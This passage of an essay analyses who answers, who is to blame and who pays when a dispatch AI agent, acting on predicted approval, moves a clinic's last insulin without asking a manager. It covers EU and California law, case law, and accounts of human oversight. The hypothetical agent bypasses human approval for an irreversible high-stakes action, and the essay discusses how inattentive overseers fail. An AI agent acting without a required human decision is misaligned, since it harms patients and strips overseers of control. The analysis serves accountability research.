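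The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is stricter. Except in some policing and border cases, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Predicting that two people would confirm it would not be enough. The contrast suggests that legislators deliberately required an actual judgment in every case for only a few systems.

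None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The requirements were delayed partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the others as still under development. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how often an overseer must actually decide something. Once Article 14 applies, violating it could also make it harder for a developer to defend a product liability case,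 because courts presume a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

### The defence that California bars

American law on AI agents is less settled. Frankfurt Kurnit expects some injured people to argue that an agent was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible, and the agent plainly could have been designed to ask about last supplies. People might also argue that the developer failed to warn customers about the risks of letting the agent act alone.

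Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Business groups feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI system had done. The Legislature then added a clause that preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and the person suing must still prove the rest of the case.

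The law therefore stops the developer from arguing in a Californian court that the software emptied the refrigerator on its own, but the developer can still blame the manager by arguing that the software did what she wanted. Predicted approval could give defendants a new way to make nearly the same excuse. It shouldn't help them much, because the developer would have to show that the manager was at fault for something she actually did, such as keeping the threshold after learning what it meant. In California, such evidence might reduce the developer's share of the blame, but under the EU directive it would not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

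### The customer knew the clinics

The developer's best reply is that the distributor knew its clinics, bought the software to serve them, and could have raised the threshold or excluded insulin. The developer did not know which clinics had only one refrigerator or how often their deliveries came, and it may sell the same product to firms that ship car parts. If it had built in an exception for everything that might matter to some customer, the software would have interrupted all of them constantly.

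Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that providers may not want to accept liability for AI agents because they can't anticipate how customers will use them and so can't estimate the risk. However, one influential theory holds that the law should place liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. This may favour holding providers liable, since users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, or to change the agent even if they do. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and customers divide the risk by contract once the law has made their rights clear. They add that, under American law, a customer can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it.

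This reply is weak if the distributor never saw the 90% default. A company that sells to medicines distributors can also know that medicines run out without knowing about a particular village. Only the developer could add a question to the software, and the distributor had the knowledge to answer it, so the easiest precaution was for the developer to ask during installation which products must never leave a site without a person's approval.

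Developers' own contracts may also undermine the reply. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to protect themselves by requiring customers to keep a human "in the loop". If a vendor does this but ships software that bypasses the human by default, using the software with its default settings breaches the vendor's own contract.

The reply is much stronger if the distributor bought a general-purpose agent and chose to connect it to the insulin stock, or if the distributor saw a clear installation question and left insulin off the list to save time. Most of the fault would then lie with the distributor. The developer might still owe the patient an explanation, but it could truthfully say that it had asked the people who knew his clinic, and tell him what they had answered.

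## Dividing responsibility in six versions of one case

Compensation is a roughly fixed amount to be divided among the manager and the two companies, but blame and answerability are not. The developer therefore doesn't necessarily have less to answer for when most of the fault lies with the distributor.

### Full responsibility and split costs

Michael Zimmerman, who argued that luck cannot change how blameworthy anyone is, criticised this way of thinking in 1985. Talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests a pie, in which each extra person makes the other slices smaller. Zimmerman denied that responsibility works like this. One person's wrongdoing does not excuse another's, so someone can be fully responsible even when others are responsible too.

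Kiener explains the point with two assassins who shoot the same man at the same moment. If either bullet would have killed him on its own, each assassin caused the death and is fully responsible for it. If it took both bullets to kill him, each assassin only contributed to the death. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible only for the proportion of an outcome that they cause. Kiener objects that this confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole outcome. Kiener argues that a death can't be divided into parts, so each assassin has to answer for all of it.

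How much blame each assassin deserves is less clear. Bernstein points out that it depends on what it means to cause something. If it means transferring energy, an assassin contributes less when both bullets are needed to kill the victim, because his own was not enough. If it means making a difference, he contributes more, because the victim would have lived without his shot.

The insulin case resembles the shooting in which both bullets were needed. The developer's flat threshold would have done little harm at a firm that ships car parts, and the distributor's clinics would have been safer with software that prompted a person about last supplies. Both companies are therefore responsible for the patient's entire hospital stay.

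Compensation is different because the payments should add up to the loss. If the patient lost $20,000, three fully responsible parties owe him $20,000 in total, not $60,000. Courts often let an injured person collect the full sum from any liable party, which can then recover some of it from the others. The manager will rarely pay anything, since employers are normally liable for what employees do in their jobs.

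### An agenda written in advance

Baum and colleagues offer a way to work out which party failed. In their account of *anticipatory oversight*, the overseer writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda.

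In one of their examples, an agent forwards a research group's unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. It has a good reason each time, but together the messages spread confidential work much too widely. The head of the group may discover only by reading the messages that she wanted a stricter rule than she had written down. The dispatch manager's agenda might similarly require the agent to keep every site supplied, put medical need before delivery costs, and ask before taking any site's last supply of a medicine.

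Such an arrangement can fail at four points:

| Failure | Insulin example | Who is responsible for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager never writes a rule about last supplies | The overseer |
| Translation | She writes one, but the software can only store a single threshold | The developer |
| Compliance | The software stores the rule and moves the insulin anyway | The developer |
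| Inspection | Nobody notices an earlier close call in the log | The overseer if she skipped the log, the developer if nobody could have understood it |

Baum and colleagues combine these failures into four "constellations" of responsibility. If the agenda was reasonable and harm occurred anyway, the overseer must answer for the harm but is not to blame. If she was careless in writing, checking or revising the agenda, she may be to blame. If the technology failed, the developer must answer. They leave the fourth constellation, which involves several overseers or several agents, for later work. One harm can belong to more than one constellation, and they agree with Zimmerman that the overseer and the developer can then both be fully answerable.

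This fits the insulin case in one important respect, because it places fault in what people could have done before the manager's meeting. But it assumes that the overseer wrote the agenda. A predictor infers one from her behaviour, which makes two of the four failures harder to identify. The developer decided that the manager's 400 past decisions would serve as her instructions, and nobody asked her to specify anything, so the missing rule about last supplies is not clearly her failure of specification. Failures of inspection are also harder to identify, because if the standard is whatever her record implies, a bad transfer that resembles her past approvals will pass.

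Baum and colleagues also build on the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's view that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the reasons that apply to a person, not just to what motivates her. A predictor of approval responds to what motivates her, so if she tends to approve whatever the hospital requests, it will learn that tendency, even though her job requires her to consider the clinics.

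Their analysis covers a single person in charge, and they say it would need further work before it applied to an institution. The insulin case involves both a manager and the company that appointed her, so using the account here means extending it. They also accept the demanding consequence that an organisation that cannot oversee a high-risk agent in this way should wait to use it.

### When she would have approved

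In all six versions of the case, the software moves the clinic's last insulin without asking, and the patient ends up in hospital. Unless a version changes these facts, the developer chose the flat 90% threshold, the distributor accepted it without checking what it would allow, and nobody showed it to the manager, so she is not to blame for it.

Both companies must answer to the patient in every version, since they contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against. On Kiener's account, the manager also owes the patient an answer if her past decisions contributed, though it may be a short one. The answers they can give vary, and Baum and colleagues list several: that the act was justified, that the speaker has an excuse, that she did not contribute, or that preventing such harm was not part of her role. Someone who can say none of these can still acknowledge what she did and apologise.

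**She would reasonably have approved.** Suppose the manager would have studied both sites and found that the hospital's patients needed the insulin more urgently. The distributor can cite that need to justify the transfer, but it must admit that nobody considered it at the time. Both companies are to blame for a careless rule. It is harder to blame them for leaving this patient without insulin, because a careful person might also have approved the transfer.

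English law has dealt with a similar question about a doctor who never came. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided the case in 1997, and PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* describes it. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Staff alerted Dr Horn, who neither went to him nor made sure that someone else did. He later stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The defendant admitted that Dr Horn had breached her duty. But her visit would have helped only if she had put a tube into his airway, and she said she would not have done so. The court therefore asked what she would have done and, if she would not have used the tube, whether that would have been negligent. It accepted her account and found that the decision would have been defensible, so the claim failed.

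The distributor could likewise argue that asking the manager would have changed nothing, and it would probably win on that point. The patient might cite the House of Lords' decision in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004) in reply. In that case, a surgeon had not warned a woman about a small, unavoidable risk of an operation. He operated with due care, but the harm occurred, and she could not show that she would never have had the operation if he had warned her. Three of the five judges still awarded her damages. According to Humphreys's case summary, they thought that without a remedy the duty to warn would be "stripped of all practical force".

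The insulin patient's position is weaker than the injured woman's, because the surgeon's duty protected a choice that was hers to make. Asking the manager would have given the patient no choice. Fairness may still favour paying him something, since he fell ill so that others could have the insulin, but the payment would not be compensation for a wrong.

**She would have approved carelessly.** In this version, the manager would have typed "yes" without reading a clear warning about the clinic. The software acts as it did before, but the distributor can no longer say that a careful person would have made the decision the software predicted. Both companies are to blame for letting software empty a clinic's refrigerator because she would probably have approved it. The manager is not to blame, because she made no careless decision that afternoon. Zimmerman would partly disagree, considering her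 as blameworthy as a manager who really did approve the transfer carelessly, though not responsible for the transfer itself.

The patient now has a better claim for compensation. If approving would have been negligent, the answer to the second question in *Bolitho* changes, and the distributor cannot escape liability by proving that its manager would have been negligent. It is less clear whether this also defeats the developer's defence, because the careless person would have been another company's employee. In court, the distributor would have to argue that its manager would have thought carefully, and the patient would have to argue that the manager would not have.

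### When she would have refused

**A well-built predictor made a mistake.** With a flat threshold of 90%, the developer would be at fault even if its predictor were perfectly calibrated, because a 6% chance of refusal was enough reason to message her. For a version without fault, suppose the developer tested the predictor on last supplies and let the software move them without asking only when the predicted chance of approval was above 99.7%. With $20,000 at stake, asking an attentive manager stops being worth $50 at about that point. The software estimated a 99.8% chance and was wrong.

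In this version, people took reasonable care and harm occurred anyway, so nobody is to blame. Kiener and Shoemaker would disagree about whether the companies still owe the patient an answer.

Negligence law would probably give the patient nothing either, and product liability would help him only if a court found the software defective. But there is a good argument that the distributor should pay. If it makes 500 such transfers a year, it saves 500 × $50 = $25,000 by not asking, and it should expect about one transfer that the manager would have refused. It could pay that patient his $20,000 and still be $5,000 better off. If skipping the question is reasonable only because it saves more than it costs, the company that keeps the savings can afford to cover the loss. Someone who thinks only wrongdoers should pay could support compensating the patient through public insurance instead.

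**The developer knew about the weakness.** Suppose instead that the developer's own tests had shown that managers approved only 70% of the last-supply transfers the software scored at 94%. The developer sold the software without fixing this or telling anyone. It is now seriously to blame, because it knew that about three in ten of these predictions would be wrong. It has neither a justification nor an excuse and should bear the final cost. If the patient collects from the distributor first, the distributor should be able to recover the money from the developer.

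If the distributor never checked how the software handled medicines that people cannot do without, it was at fault, however badly the developer behaved. The distributor might say that the developer's conduct was so much worse that its own hardly matters, but this assumes that more responsibility for one party means less for the other. It has a better defence if the developer assured it that the scores were reliable for last supplies, because having reason to believe that would be an excuse. If the developer had disclosed the weakness in writing and the distributor ignored it, both would be seriously to blame and should split the cost.

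### When there was no judgment to predict

**She had no view.** Suppose the manager had never considered how to choose between a clinic's last supply and a hospital's greater need, and her answer would have depended on how the agent worded the question. Then the 94% doesn't correspond to any judgment she held. The developer is to blame for letting the software treat a guess as her approval when her record contained no comparable cases, and the distributor for leaving a policy question to the software's inference.

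The manager arguably should have had a view. Baum and colleagues point out that roles bring unwritten obligations, and someone who dispatches medicines should presumably know that the last of a supply needs special care. But they note that roles can conflict. Her job requires her to supply both the clinic and the hospital, and she may not have been told which comes first. If setting priorities was part of her job and she had neglected it for months, she would share the blame. Otherwise the distributor should have decided.

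Compensation for negligence is especially uncertain here. A court applying *Bolitho* would have to decide what she would have done, and there may be no fact about that. Asking whether approval would have been negligent does not help the patient either if approving and refusing were both reasonable. He could lose because he could not prove something that was neither true nor false. Both companies should still compensate him, since they used a number in place of a decision that someone needed to make.

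**She trained the predictor on approvals she never read.** Suppose the manager had approved all 400 past requests without opening them. Her record would look the same as if she had read each one and approved it. A statistician who took these approvals at face value could be 95% confident that the manager refuses fewer than 0.75% of such requests. The software might therefore put the probability of her approval above 99%, and the transfer could pass even a strict threshold.

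The manager is to blame for approving requests without reading them. If she knew the software would learn from her answers, she is also to blame for the kind of harm that followed. The distributor is at fault too if it sent her more requests than she could read carefully.

The developer could easily have caught the problem by mixing in a few harmless test requests that any attentive reader would refuse. An overseer who stops 90% of bad requests would miss two in a row 1% of the time, while one who stops 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers, would miss both about 75% of the time. A developer that never ran such a check cannot use the manager's habits as an excuse.

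All three may therefore be fully to blame, while the two companies divide the cost of the loss. They could divide it according to how much each contributed, how serious each one's fault was, or which could more easily have insured against it. These methods can give different results, and Zimmerman's point about blame doesn't help choose between them.

### The six versions compared

| What the manager would have done | Who must answer | Who is to blame | Who should pay | Main disagreement |
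|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably approved | Both companies, and the manager for any contribution | Both companies for the careless rule, but probably not for the harm | Perhaps the distributor, out of fairness | Whether a duty to ask matters if the answer would have been the same |
| Approved carelessly | The same | Both companies | Both companies, though the developer's liability is less certain | Whether she is blameworthy for what she would have done |
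| Refused, and a well-built predictor erred | The same | Nobody | The distributor, or public insurance | Whether anyone owes an answer or money without fault |
| Refused, and the developer knew of the weakness | The same, but the developer has most to explain | The developer above all, and the distributor if it failed to check | The developer in the end, or both if the distributor ignored a warning | How much an assurance from the developer excuses the distributor |
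| Had no view | The same | Both companies, and the manager if setting priorities was her job | Both companies | Whether there is any fact about what she would have done |
| Approved without reading, as in the record that trained the predictor | Both companies and the manager | The manager if she knew the software learned from her, the developer for not checking, and the distributor if it overloaded her | Both companies | How far to trace the harm to her habits, and how to split the cost |

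The patient would struggle to find out which row describes his case, because the log could show the same 94% whether the manager would have approved carefully, approved carelessly, refused or had no idea. Under the rule in *Bolitho*, he would have to prove what she would have done, even though the evidence is missing because the software did not ask her. It would be fairer to make the companies prove that she would have approved and that her approval would have been reasonable.
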